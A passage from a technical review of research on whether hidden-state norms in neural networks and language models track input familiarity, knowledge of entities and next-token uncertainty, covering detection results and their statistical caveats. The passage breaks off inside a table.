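The choice of layer also matters. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) picks the block of layers where the norm best separates training images from artificial unfamiliar ones, instead of assuming the last block is best. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), whose tests include vision transformers, reports feature norms that violate the assumptions of detectors such as Park and colleagues' and suggests that these detectors may need special training methods. So even in image models,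 familiar inputs don't reliably get longer vectors.

### Moving away from the training data

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, connect short vectors to cautious predictions. They argue that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs move towards the prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this prediction matches the share of each class among the training labels and usually has high entropy.

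One of their tests used a task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for choosing any one class is −3.5, so the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict these rewards for CIFAR-10 images and then added noise to the images. The predictions moved towards the constant values, and the network abstained more often.

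Across eight datasets and three loss functions, Kang and colleagues found that a network's outputs moved closer to the constant guess as the test data became less familiar. They measured unfamiliarity by training a second model to tell the test data from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant that it couldn't, and 1 meant that it always could.

To explain the drift, they measured vector lengths in three image models. They rotated handwritten digits for a four-layer network, added noise to CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet20, and gave sketches and artistic renditions to a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. At each layer, they multiplied the features by the layer's weights and compared the average squared length of the result with the average for normal images. In the later layers, the length fell as the inputs became less familiar.

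In their explanation, training makes each weight matrix respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of familiar images lie mostly along them. Suppose a matrix keeps the first entry of a vector and multiplies the second by 0.1. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have length 3.16, but the matrix turns them into (3, 0.1) and (1, 0.3), with lengths 3.00 and 1.04. An unfamiliar input that lies mostly along directions the matrices shrink loses length at each such step. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which are constants the network adds regardless of the input, and these approximate the best single guess for all inputs.

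Kang and colleagues prove a version of this for deep networks without normalisation, under an idealised form of gradient descent. In these networks, each weight matrix responds almost entirely to a single direction. If an input's features have only a small component along that direction in even one layer, the network's final output for that input is small. The researchers hypothesise, but don't prove, that unfamiliar inputs have such small components because training never optimises the network for them.

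Unfamiliar inputs sometimes have longer vectors instead. Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead the network, and these adversarial digits had longer vectors than normal digits at every layer. In a network that estimates age from face photographs, blurring shortened the vectors, but scattered noisy pixels lengthened them and raised the estimated age. The researchers suspect that the network treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore have a long vector if it activates a feature the network has learned.

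The evidence from language is limited. The only text experiment used DistilBERT, a small transformer, to classify Amazon reviews from new groups of users. It measured how far the outputs were from the constant guess, but not the norms. It also included only the new reviews that the model had misclassified, so the outputs' drift toward the constant guess could partly reflect lower confidence on errors.

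Later work on language models cites Kang and colleagues for a link between the norm and how often a model has seen an entity. Their experiments don't test this link, because they vary rotation, noise, visual style and the users who write the reviews, but not how often an item appears in training. A sentence about an obscure person can be ordinary English, so it may not be unfamiliar in the way a rotated digit is.

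### What remains after rescaling

A pre-norm model rescales the final state before computing the output, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that state's length is zero, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The cross-entropy argument therefore fails for the final state. For the same reason, a short final state can't push the output towards a constant guess.

In earlier layers, length does affect the loss, because later updates have less effect on a longer state. But this doesn't clearly favour longer states for familiar inputs, since those updates could either spoil a good prediction or correct a bad one.

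Vector length can track familiarity even when the training loss doesn't depend on it. Haas (2023), in *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization*, trained ResNets with feature vectors rescaled to a fixed length and removed the rescaling at test time. Familiar images then had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, and the norm indicated uncertainty much better than in networks trained without the rescaling.

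One possible cause is geometric. If the loss doesn't depend on a vector's length, its gradient is perpendicular to the vector, and a perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. For example, moving (4, 0), which has length 4, by (0, 3) gives (4, 3), which has length 5. Inputs that training has adjusted many times could therefore end up with longer vectors. This argument is only suggestive, because training changes weights that all inputs share and doesn't move each vector separately, so the steps need not be perpendicular. Weight decay also counteracts the growth.

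The mechanism that Kang and colleagues propose could also work when vectors are rescaled. They found similar trends in small image networks with LayerNorm, which makes sense because they measured length after multiplying by the weights. A vector of standard length still gives a short product if it points in a direction that the weights shrink strongly.

In a transformer, the corresponding quantity is the size of the update that a sublayer adds to the residual stream. If sublayers write larger updates for a familiar name, and those updates point in similar directions, the hidden state at the name will grow longer across layers. This is a reason to expect longer middle-layer states for familiar entities, even though the model rescales the state before every sublayer. The image experiments don't show that this growth happens in language models.

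### Long vectors for informative words

A separate line of research began with word vectors, which represent each word by the same vector in every sentence. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2023) studied skip-gram with negative sampling, which trains the vectors to distinguish words that occur near a given word from randomly drawn ones. The paper showed that the squared norm of a word's vector approximates how much the word changes the expected distribution of nearby words.

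They measure that change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(w) = Σ_w′ p(w′|w) · log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

Here p(w′|w) is the probability of finding w′ near w, and p(w′) is the unigram distribution, which ignores context. In the corpus that Oyama and colleagues used, "the" has a divergence of only 0.04, because almost any word can appear near it. "Dasyprocta", the name of a genus of rodents, has a divergence of 10.27.

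The derivation treats the distribution of nearby words as a function of the vector u:

p(w′|u) = q(w′) · exp(u · v_w′ − ψ(u))

Here q is a fixed base distribution, v_w′ is a second vector for each word, used when it appears as context, and ψ(u) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose some vector u₀ produces the unigram distribution. The divergence between the distributions for u and u₀ is zero when the two vectors are equal, and it grows in every direction from there, so its first-order terms vanish. The leading term is quadratic:

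2 · KL(w) ≈ (u_w − u₀)ᵀ G (u_w − u₀)

The matrix G is the covariance of the context vectors, weighted by word frequency, so it gives more weight to directions in which the context vectors vary more. Since training doesn't produce u₀, Oyama and colleagues replace it with ū, the frequency-weighted average of all the word vectors. The right-hand side is then the squared norm of the centred vector after it has been multiplied by the square root of G.

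They trained 300-dimensional vectors on a corpus of 17 million words. Among words that appeared more than 1,000 times, the divergence accounted for 83 per cent of the variance in the squared norm, even without centring or multiplying by G. In separate experiments, they corrected for the effect of word frequency on both quantities.

This result counts against the idea that familiar inputs get longer vectors, because the most common words have the shortest ones. But when the researchers used a much larger Wikipedia corpus and cut the number of passes over it from 100 to 10, the linear relation disappeared, and words that appeared fewer than about 100 times had shorter vectors again. They attribute this to incomplete training. A rare word's vector may be short because the model has barely learned the word, while a common word's vector is short because the word is uninformative.

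### From words to hidden states

Oyama and colleagues extend the theorem to any model that ends in a softmax. Here u is the vector that the unembedding multiplies, p(·|u) is the model's distribution over tokens at that position, and ū is the average of u over all positions in the training text. The squared norm of u, after the same centring and transformation, should approximate twice the divergence between the model's prediction and the unigram distribution.

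A less certain next-token prediction can diverge more from the unigram distribution. Suppose "the" makes up 5 per cent of all text. If a model is certain that the next word is "the", the divergence is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If it spreads its probability evenly over a thousand rare words, each making up one millionth of all text, the divergence is log(0.001/0.000001), or about 6.9. The theorem associates the second prediction with a longer vector, even though it is far less certain. The quadratic approximation is rough for both predictions because they are far from the unigram distribution.

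The length in the theorem also differs from the hidden-state norm. In a pre-norm model, it is the distance between the rescaled final state and an average one, and that distance doesn't depend on the state's norm before rescaling.

Oyama and colleagues tested final-layer states on 2,000 sentences and found a much weaker fit than for word vectors. The table gives the share of variance that a straight line explains, from 0 to 1, with and without the transformation by G.

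| Model | Without G | With G |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

They conclude that the relationship is approximately linear overall. This overstates the fit for GPT-2 and Llama 2, the two models that predict the next token. The transformation the theory calls for also worsened the fit for BERT and RoBERTa.

Amigó, Ghajari and colleagues (2025), in *On the Correspondence between the Squared Norm and Information Content*, looked for conditions under which such a relationship must hold. They use a simpler measure, information content, defined as −log P(w), which is higher for rarer words. Their conditions are that information content rises smoothly and strictly with the norm, and that each entry of the vector contributes separately to a sum. The only function that meets both conditions is a constant times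 the sum of the squared entries, so information content must be proportional to the squared norm. But the first condition already assumes that the norm tracks information, so the theorem establishes the form of the relationship without showing that it exists.

Amigó and colleagues first found very low correlations in their experiments on 5,000 common words, which they attributed to words that were rare in their corpus but common elsewhere. They then grouped the words by information content, averaged each group and correlated the averages, using whichever method of combining subword tokens worked best for each model. These correlations ranged from 0.971 for LLaMA 3.1 8B to 0.997 for Word2Vec. Averaging removes the differences between words in the same group, so the high correlations show a trend across groups but are weak evidence that the norm is informative for a single word.

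They also measured texts of 1 to 2,000 tokens, assuming that information should grow steadily with length. The squared norm of the average vector tended to fall as texts got longer, while that of the summed vector grew faster and faster. Dividing the summed vector by the square root of the number of tokens made its squared norm grow steadily. The squared norm of LLaMA's end-of-text token levelled off at around 100 tokens. The norms of individual tokens in context showed no consistent pattern across models.

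### Sparser states are not necessarily shorter

The most direct recent evidence that familiarity shapes a language model's last hidden state concerns sparsity, the degree to which a few entries dominate the vector. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured sparsity mainly with Top-k Energy, the share of the squared length that comes from the largest k per cent of the entries. The measurements used the state at the last token of the prompt, after the final layer, where the effect was clearest.

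Harder inputs gave sparser hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, sparsity rose with the difficulty of maths problems across the five levels of the MATH-500 benchmark, with absolute correlations above 0.89. In Qwen2.5-3B, it also rose when multiple-choice questions had more wrong options or when the context contradicted what the model had learned. Longer contexts had the same effect. The trend is clear for whole datasets but noisy for single examples, which limits its use for judging one answer.

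Difficulty is only loosely related to familiarity, so Jin and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on an artificial set of facts and rules. They tested each model on facts it had seen, on new conclusions from familiar kinds of reasoning, and on conclusions outside the training distribution. In the largest model, after 2,000 training steps, accuracy was 83, 63 and 34 per cent, and the largest 10 per cent of the vector's entries supplied 46.1, 46.4 and 46.7 per cent of its squared length. These shares rise in the order their hypothesis predicts, but the differences are tiny, and the smaller models showed no clear trend.

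They also tracked sparsity during training. For a fixed set of training examples, the share from the top 5 per cent of entries rose from about 0.275 to a peak of 0.318, then fell back to about 0.278 while accuracy stayed high. They interpret this as the model first relying on a few strong entries and later spreading what it has learned over many. Inputs unlike the training data don't get as far through the second stage.

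The apparent conflict with the image results, where Park and colleagues found fewer active neurons for familiar inputs, may come from a difference in measurement. Park and colleagues counted neurons with non-zero output, while Jin and colleagues measured how unevenly the squared length is spread over the entries of a hidden state. A vector can have many non-zero entries and still get most of its length from a few.

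Top-k Energy is a ratio that doesn't change when the whole state is multiplied by a constant, so it doesn't measure the state's length. For example, the vector (3, 3, 3, 3) has norm 6, and each entry supplies 25 per cent of the squared length. Raising the first entry to 9 gives (9, 3, 3, 3), with norm 10.4, while lowering the other three to 1 gives (3, 1, 1, 1), with norm 3.5. Both changes raise the first entry's share of the squared length to 75 per cent. The sparser states that Jin and colleagues found for unfamiliar inputs could therefore be longer or shorter than those for familiar ones.

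## Is the norm larger for things the model knows?

The norm was slightly larger for things the model knows in the most direct test of this question. Cheang and colleagues measured hidden states at people's names in LLaMA-3-8B. In the middle layers, the norm was about 5 per cent smaller when the model answered wrongly without drawing on any strong association with the person than when it answered correctly. When the model drew on such an association but still answered wrongly, the norm was as large as for correct answers. The norm therefore reflected familiarity with the person and didn't distinguish correct answers from the errors that familiarity produces.

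### Sorting the errors

Cheang and colleagues turned Wikidata facts about people into prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They used four kinds of fact (father, mother, spouse and date of birth) because each has a single answer that is easy to check and hard to guess from the person's name alone. They ran the same 12,293 prompts through LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, always taking the most probable next token.

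In a second test, they measured how much each wrong answer depended on the person's name. They reran the prompt with attention from later tokens to the name's tokens blocked, and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block. If the probabilities barely change, the model would have given much the same answer for anyone.

They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. Suppose the model gives "Robert" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. If blocking the name changes these to 0.3 and 0.7, the JS divergence is about 0.30 bits. If it changes them only to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.01 bits.

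Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence over all correct answers. They call an error above it an associated hallucination and an error below it an unassociated one. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, and Mistral gave 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. About 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated.

This threshold is strict. Many correct answers must fall below their own average, so an error could depend on the name as much as those answers do and still count as unassociated. The correct answers also include any lucky guesses, because the researchers didn't apply the same test to them. Both problems would tend to make the gap between unassociated errors and correct answers look smaller.

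### A gap of about 5 per cent

Cheang and colleagues found that in LLaMA, hidden states at the name had smaller norms for unassociated errors than for correct answers in nearly all layers. The ratio of the average norms fell to about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15, while the ratio for associated errors stayed close to 1 throughout. In Mistral, unassociated errors also had smaller norms than associated ones, most clearly in the earlier layers.

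A 5 per cent gap between averages may not help much in telling whether the model knows a particular name. That depends on how widely the norms vary within each group, which the ratios don't show. If the norms in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the mean, the gap would give an AUROC of about 0.76. With a standard deviation of 13 per cent, as in the final states of the small Qwen3 model mentioned earlier, the AUROC would be about 0.61. Cheang and colleagues didn't test the norm by itself as a detector.

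The researchers looked for the mechanism that Kang and colleagues proposed for image networks, in which weights amplify familiar inputs more than unfamiliar ones. They measured what share of the squared length of an MLP's neuron activations lay in the directions that its output weights stretch most. At the layer with the largest norm gap, this share was lower for unassociated errors than for associated ones in both models.

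This result makes it more plausible that MLPs write larger updates for familiar names and so lengthen their hidden states, but it doesn't measure those updates. A share of squared length doesn't give the length of the activation vector, and the researchers looked only at the layer with the largest gap.

Attention reads a rescaled state, so the larger norm at the name also doesn't explain why the model uses the name more. Cheang and colleagues separately measured the norm of what attention writes from the name into the last position of the prompt. In LLaMA's middle layers, this norm was large for correct answers and associated errors, and consistently smaller for unassociated errors. They acknowledge that this difference partly results from the study's design, since they had sorted the errors by blocking that same attention.

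Output entropy at the last position followed a similar pattern. It was low for correct answers and associated errors, and much higher for unassociated errors. A model that names the wrong father for a well-known person can therefore have a hidden state of normal length at the person's name and a confident prediction at the last position.

### Which errors can a detector find?

Cheang and colleagues trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. They also tried two signals that don't need hidden states: the probability of the answer's tokens and the person's monthly Wikipedia page views. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

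| Signal | Unassociated errors vs correct | Associated errors vs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's final state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral showed the same pattern. The last-token probe, for example, scored 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones. (The paper gives two different sets of Mistral results for the name probe and for page views, but in both sets the scores are above 0.8 for unassociated errors and below 0.6 for associated ones.)

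The norm would probably not match these scores, because a probe can use every direction in the hidden state. The researchers also normalised the features before training. If that means they scaled each vector to the same length, the probes could not have used the norm. The associated errors are harder to detect with any such signal, and even a trained probe ranked them only moderately better than chance.

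Sampling also worked less well for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues generated five answers to each of 200 prompts per group and scored how consistent the answers were in meaning. In both models, this score had an AUROC of about 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. The model tends to repeat an associated error, just as it repeats a correct answer.

The same split appeared when they fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82 per cent of new ones, but also 28 per cent of associated errors and 29.5 per cent of the questions it used to answer correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33 per cent of new associated errors.

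### Famous, obscure and invented names

Cheang and colleagues' groups depend on the model's answers. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) instead chose names by how well known they are and read the hidden activity before the model answered. The study used four models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, from Bielik, a family of language models built for Polish.

The names came from four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that sound Polish. The prompt asked, in Polish, "Who is [name]? Answer in one sentence", with "What is" for cities. Brzezinka read the activations at the prompt's last token.

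The study measured how concentrated the activity inside an MLP is, which differs from the length of the hidden state. For neuron activations a, it computed each neuron's share of the total squared activation, then two summaries of those shares:

p_i = a_i² / Σ_j a_j²

IPR = Σ_i p_i²

S = −Σ_i p_i · log p_i

When a few neurons dominate, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high and the entropy S is low. For activations (3, −4, 12), the IPR is 0.74, equivalent to about 1.4 equally active neurons. For (7, 7, 7), it is 0.33, equivalent to three. Like the sparsity that Jin and colleagues measured, both depend only on the relative sizes of the activations, not on the vector's length.

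The Bielik results therefore can't show that famous names have larger hidden-state norms. They show whether a summary of a model's activity, computed in one pass without labels, can detect familiarity. The study also included controls that any test of the norm would need.

The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 across all four models and domains. A probe scored 0.99 to 1.00. These figures are the best over dozens of layers, so Brzezinka estimated how high the best score would be by chance, shuffling the famous and invented labels for the athletes 10,000 times and searching all the layers each time. The best shuffled scores averaged about 0.65, and their 95th percentile was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the model. This permutation floor is a fairer baseline than 0.5. Choosing the layer on half of the names and testing on the other half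 still gave 0.93 to 0.97.

The number of tokens in an athlete's name scored 0.68 with the two smaller models' tokenizer and 0.61 with the two larger models' tokenizer. Name length was therefore a weak predictor and couldn't account for the main result.

The near-perfect scores still call for caution. Brzezinka counted an AUROC of 0.1 as 0.9, so a layer scored equally well whether the signal was higher or lower for familiar names. Brzezinka interprets concentrated activity as the sign of a familiar name, but these scores don't show that the direction is the same in every layer. The best layer also varied between models.

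The result also depended on how the study handled extreme activations. Brzezinka clipped activations above the 99th percentile before computing the shares, and this setting gave the highest scores of the four tried on the smallest model. With the other three settings, the best layer still scored between 0.84 and 0.91. At layer 22, however, which Brzezinka highlights for that model, clipping at the 95th percentile lowered the entropy measure's score to 0.51. Familiarity seems to be detectable at some layer, but a fixed threshold at one layer would be unreliable.

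### How much comes from the name itself?

Invented names contain unusual letter sequences, and a model could react to those even if it doesn't distinguish famous people from obscure ones. The best control in the Bielik study compares famous and obscure real names instead. For athletes, concentration separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. Token count separated them with an AUROC of 0.69 using the smaller models' tokenizer and 0.52 using the larger models' tokenizer.

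Concentration also separated obscure real names from invented ones, with scores of 0.70 to 0.82. A measure of familiarity alone should score about 0.5 on this comparison, because the model has learned almost nothing about either group. Brzezinka treats these scores as an upper limit on how much the form of the name contributes, since the model may have learned a little about the obscure people.

The signal looked weaker on a harder set of names. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used 1,200 real Polish entities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. In the largest model from each of four families, concentration scored only 0.66 to 0.75 at separating real names from invented ones. A classifier that saw only the letters of the name scored 0.79, and a trained probe scored 0.86 to 0.93.

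Part of that drop is expected if the norm tracks familiarity, because the real names now included many that rarely appeared in the models' training data. But the drop also means that the scores of 0.95 to 1.00 came from comparing very famous people with invented ones. A signal that separates Robert Lewandowski from an invented footballer may work much less well for less famous real people.

The norm can also reflect the form of a name. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real ones. The norm of the entity token's input embedding was smaller for the invented entities and distinguished the two groups with 83 per cent accuracy.

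An embedding doesn't depend on context, so its norm reflects only which tokens the name contains, not whether the model recognises the whole name. The test was also small and used obviously made-up names. But 83 per cent is a high baseline. A larger norm at familiar names in later layers, after accounting for the embedding's norm, would be better evidence of learned knowledge.

Ferrando and colleagues tested a related explanation for the sparse-autoencoder features that respond to known and unknown entities. The tokens of a famous name are easier to predict from one another than those of an obscure name, so the features might simply track token probability. Tokens that activated the unknown-entity features did tend to have lower probability, but the effect was modest. Nobody has shown that the effect is also modest for the norm, which sums over every direction in the state and so can't isolate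 an entity-recognition feature.

### Recognising a person and knowing the facts

The Bielik study also tested whether concentration could predict correct answers. It sampled five answers about each of 42 famous athletes, and a second language model judged them. When all five answers had to be correct, the four models got 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes right, in order of size. A rule that allowed harmless omissions gave 6, 16, 24 and 33.

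The smallest model's activations separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, yet the model answered hardly any questions about the famous ones fully correctly. Much of the difference comes from errors of detail. For example, a model may identify Lewandowski as a footballer but credit him with a world title he never won. The strict grading rule also penalised answers cut off by the length limit, so the strict counts overstate the gap in knowledge.

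Brzezinka compared the famous athletes the model described correctly with those it got wrong. In the eight combinations of model and marking rule that had at least eight athletes in each group, the better concentration measure scored between 0.68 and 0.78. This is close to the permutation floor of about 0.71 for the larger comparison of 84 names, and the floor is probably higher with only 42 names.

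In the 11-billion-parameter model, concentration scored 0.68, no better than the entropy of the first answer token, at 0.70. A probe reached 0.93 on the same athletes, so the hidden states may contain some information about correctness that concentration misses. But the probe scored only 0.58 on the most balanced comparison in the smallest model. The study found no reliable signal for correctness, but it is too small to rule one out.

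The paper contrasts this failure with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 to 0.87 at predicting errors in the three larger models, but that test covered all 126 athletes, including obscure and invented ones. Answers about those athletes are nearly always wrong, so semantic entropy could score well partly by detecting unfamiliar names. The two results therefore don't measure the same ability.

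Models don't always act on the signal. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, the Bielik models refused twice and hedged once, although a third of the athletes didn't exist. Gemma-4-12B, which Brzezinka tested with the same prompts, did refuse some questions, and the follow-up study changed how often it refused by adding vectors to its hidden states at layer 30. A vector pointing from familiar towards unfamiliar athletes raised refusals about famous athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. The opposite vector cut refusals about the other athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model then made up biographies. Random vectors of the same length damaged the text but produced no refusals.

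In that model, refusal depends on the direction of the change, not just on its size. This makes it harder to argue that the model itself uses the norm to judge familiarity. The norm could still be a side effect that is useful to an observer.

### Is popularity a confound or the cause?

In LLaMA, the mix of answers changed sharply with the person's monthly Wikipedia page views. Cheang and colleagues split the people into three bins:

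| Page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bin | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest bin | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Errors about popular people are therefore much more likely to be associated errors, which make up 29 per cent of all errors in the highest popularity bin and about 1 per cent in the lowest. A detector based on familiarity works worst on the people users ask about most.

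Page views alone were also nearly as good as the trained probes at finding unassociated errors, scoring 0.87 against 0.91 for the probe on the name. The hidden-state signal may therefore be only an indirect measure of fame. Whether that matters depends on what one means by confidence.

Frequent exposure in training causes familiarity, so removing the effect of exposure from a measure of familiarity would remove most of the signal. Page views are only a proxy for that exposure. They count how often people read about someone, and both readership and training text reflect how famous the person is.

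Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked page views as a proxy for training exposure by counting mentions of 2,000 entities in 7.4 trillion tokens of the OLMo models' published training text. The Spearman correlation between page views and mentions averaged 0.76 across five types of entity and was 0.82 for people.

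That figure overstates how well page views track mentions, because for each type the researchers chose the 200 least and 200 most mentioned of 5,000 candidates. Among the least mentioned, the average correlation was 0.10, and for people it was 0.003. Among the most mentioned people, it was 0.56. Page views can therefore distinguish the famous from the obscure, but they are almost useless for judging which of two obscure people a model has seen more often.

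Better evidence that exposure matters comes from comparing models with different training on the same entities. Brzezinka correlated a probe's familiarity score with Polish page views. The correlation was 0.10 for Mistral-NeMo-12B and 0.28 for PLLuM-12B, which was made by continuing Mistral-NeMo's training on Polish text. The same kind of training raised the correlation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.19 to 0.36. The page views were the same in both comparisons, so the change must come from the training. Qwen3 and Gemma-4 models, which didn't specialise in Polish, had correlations of 0.11 or less at every size.

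The same holds for what models can answer. *AFCS* (2026) replaced 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in a late stage of OLMo-3-7B's training with synthetic text written around individual facts. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, was 26.1 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent with the ordinary mix. In a separate comparison with another method of generating training text, the gains were largest for rarely viewed entities.

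But how often a name appears doesn't fully explain how well a model knows it. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks entity mentions through known training data, found that a 1-billion-parameter model answered more accurately when the training text had named the entities explicitly together, which a simple count of mentions doesn't capture. Popularity also helps some models more than others. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2's recall of facts rose from 0.35 for the least popular entities to 0.47 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed near 0.09 at every popularity level.

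Popularity is a confound when the norm is used to predict correctness. Models answer more questions correctly about popular people, so a norm that tracked only popularity would seem to predict right answers in a set that mixed well-known and obscure people, but it would add nothing if everyone in the set were equally well known. Token frequency is a possible confound for both meanings of "knows", because it can affect the norm by itself and famous people's names may contain more common tokens.

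Brzezinka found that the probe's score still helped to predict errors in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after accounting for page views and domain, so a familiarity signal can carry information that page views do not. The Qwen3 result is fragile because the model gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real entities, and the test used a probe rather than the norm. An equivalent test for the norm would compare people with similar numbers of training mentions and check whether the hidden state at the name still has a larger norm when the model answers correctly. Cheang and colleagues report the norm gap only for all levels of popularity combined, so it is unclear how much of the 5 per cent gap would remain in that comparison.

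## Does the norm track uncertainty about the next token?

At the tokens a model generates, a larger hidden-state norm seems to go with less certainty about the next token, whereas at a person's name it went with slightly more familiarity. Zhang and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.67 between the norm and output entropy in the late layers of four models. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) reports a correlation below about 0.15 in the middle layers of two older models, but its method can't show the direction.

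### Late layers in four models

Zhang and colleagues used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and LLaMA3-8B. The data were the models' responses to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers took the entropy of the final output and computed its Spearman correlation with four quantities from the last quarter of the layers:

| Late-layer quantity | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | LLaMA3-8B |
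|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the hidden state | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Entropy of the state's entries | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| Entropy of the layer's own prediction | −0.23 | −0.32 | −0.28 | −0.35 |
| Attention entropy | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The second row treats the hidden state itself as a list of logits. The third multiplies an intermediate layer's hidden state by the unembedding matrix, as if the model stopped at that layer. Attention entropy measures how widely attention spreads over the text so far.

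The correlations in the first row are all positive, so longer vectors tended to go with less certainty. Entropy neurons have an effect in the same direction. A correlation of 0.63 means the norm's ranking accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in the entropy ranking. For LLaMA3-8B, the share is 27 per cent.

These figures are hard to interpret for a single token because the description of the calculation doesn't specify which norms the researchers paired with which entropies. The final output has one entropy per token, whichever layer the norm comes from, so the comparison must run across tokens or larger units such as whole responses. Averaging over responses would remove the variation between neighbouring tokens and could raise the correlation substantially. Pooling the norms from all the late layers would probably lower the correlation, because norms grow with depth and the final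 entropy has no corresponding change.

The MMLU-Pro responses came in pairs, one with written-out reasoning and one that answered directly, and the two kinds differ in average norm. If the calculation combined them, part of the correlation could reflect the kind of response instead of the uncertainty at each token. The correlations also aren't adjusted for how common a token is or where it falls in the response.

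In the row for the layer's own prediction, Zhang and colleagues report negative correlations with the final entropy. These look wrong at first because the last layer's prediction is the model's output, so its entropy should equal the final entropy, and the entropy in the layers just before it should be close. The likely cause is that their formula multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding without the final rescaling.

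In the earlier toy model, the state (4, 2, 0) gives logits of 4 and 2 without rescaling, so p(A) is 0.88, while the state (8, 4, 0) gives logits of 8 and 4, so p(A) is 0.98. The model itself would give 0.90 for both. This measure therefore gives long vectors high confidence whatever the model goes on to predict. If long vectors go with high final entropy, the measure will tend to be higher when the model is less certain.

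Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, apply the final LayerNorm before reading predictions from intermediate layers. Predictions read this way would be a much stronger baseline for the norm, so Zhang and colleagues' table doesn't show that the norm tracks entropy better than an intermediate prediction does.

### A weaker relation in the middle layers

King and colleagues mainly studied curvature, which is how sharply the path of hidden states bends from one token to the next, and included vector length as a control. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and Pythia-2.8B, which has 32. They ran the models on 5,815 ordinary sentences of 10 to 30 tokens and on narrative passages from LAMBADA, chosen because people can guess the last word only from the whole passage.

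At each layer, they averaged the norms of three consecutive preceding tokens and fitted a line that predicts next-token entropy from this average. They tested the fit with ten-fold cross-validation, correlating the predicted entropies with the true values in each held-out tenth of the data.

This correlation compares the fitted line's predictions with the true entropies, so it measures the strength of a relation but not its direction. If entropy fell by 1 bit whenever the norm rose by 10, the line would slope downwards, its predictions would match the true entropies, and the correlation would be 1. The correlation would also be 1 if entropy rose by 1 bit instead. So the results for vector length can't confirm or contradict the positive sign that Zhang and colleagues found.

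Curvature correlated only weakly with entropy, reaching about 0.15 in the middle layers, or roughly 2 per cent of the variance. Vector length did worse in those layers, and King and colleagues describe its relation to entropy as "weaker or later-emerging".

If the relation does grow towards the output, the two studies may not conflict, since Zhang and colleagues looked only at the last quarter of the layers. Entropy neurons sit in the last layer, so any part of the relation that comes from them could appear only there. King and colleagues also used text written by people, while Zhang and colleagues used text generated by the models. Averaging over three tokens dilutes whatever is specific to the state that makes the prediction. A straight-line fit misses part of any curved relation, which a rank correlation would pick up.

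### Comparing one model with another

*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) recorded norms and entropies while four small models answered the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The models always chose the most probable token.

| Model | Mean norm | Mean change between tokens | Mean output entropy |
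|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 6,420 | 1,601 | 0.68 |
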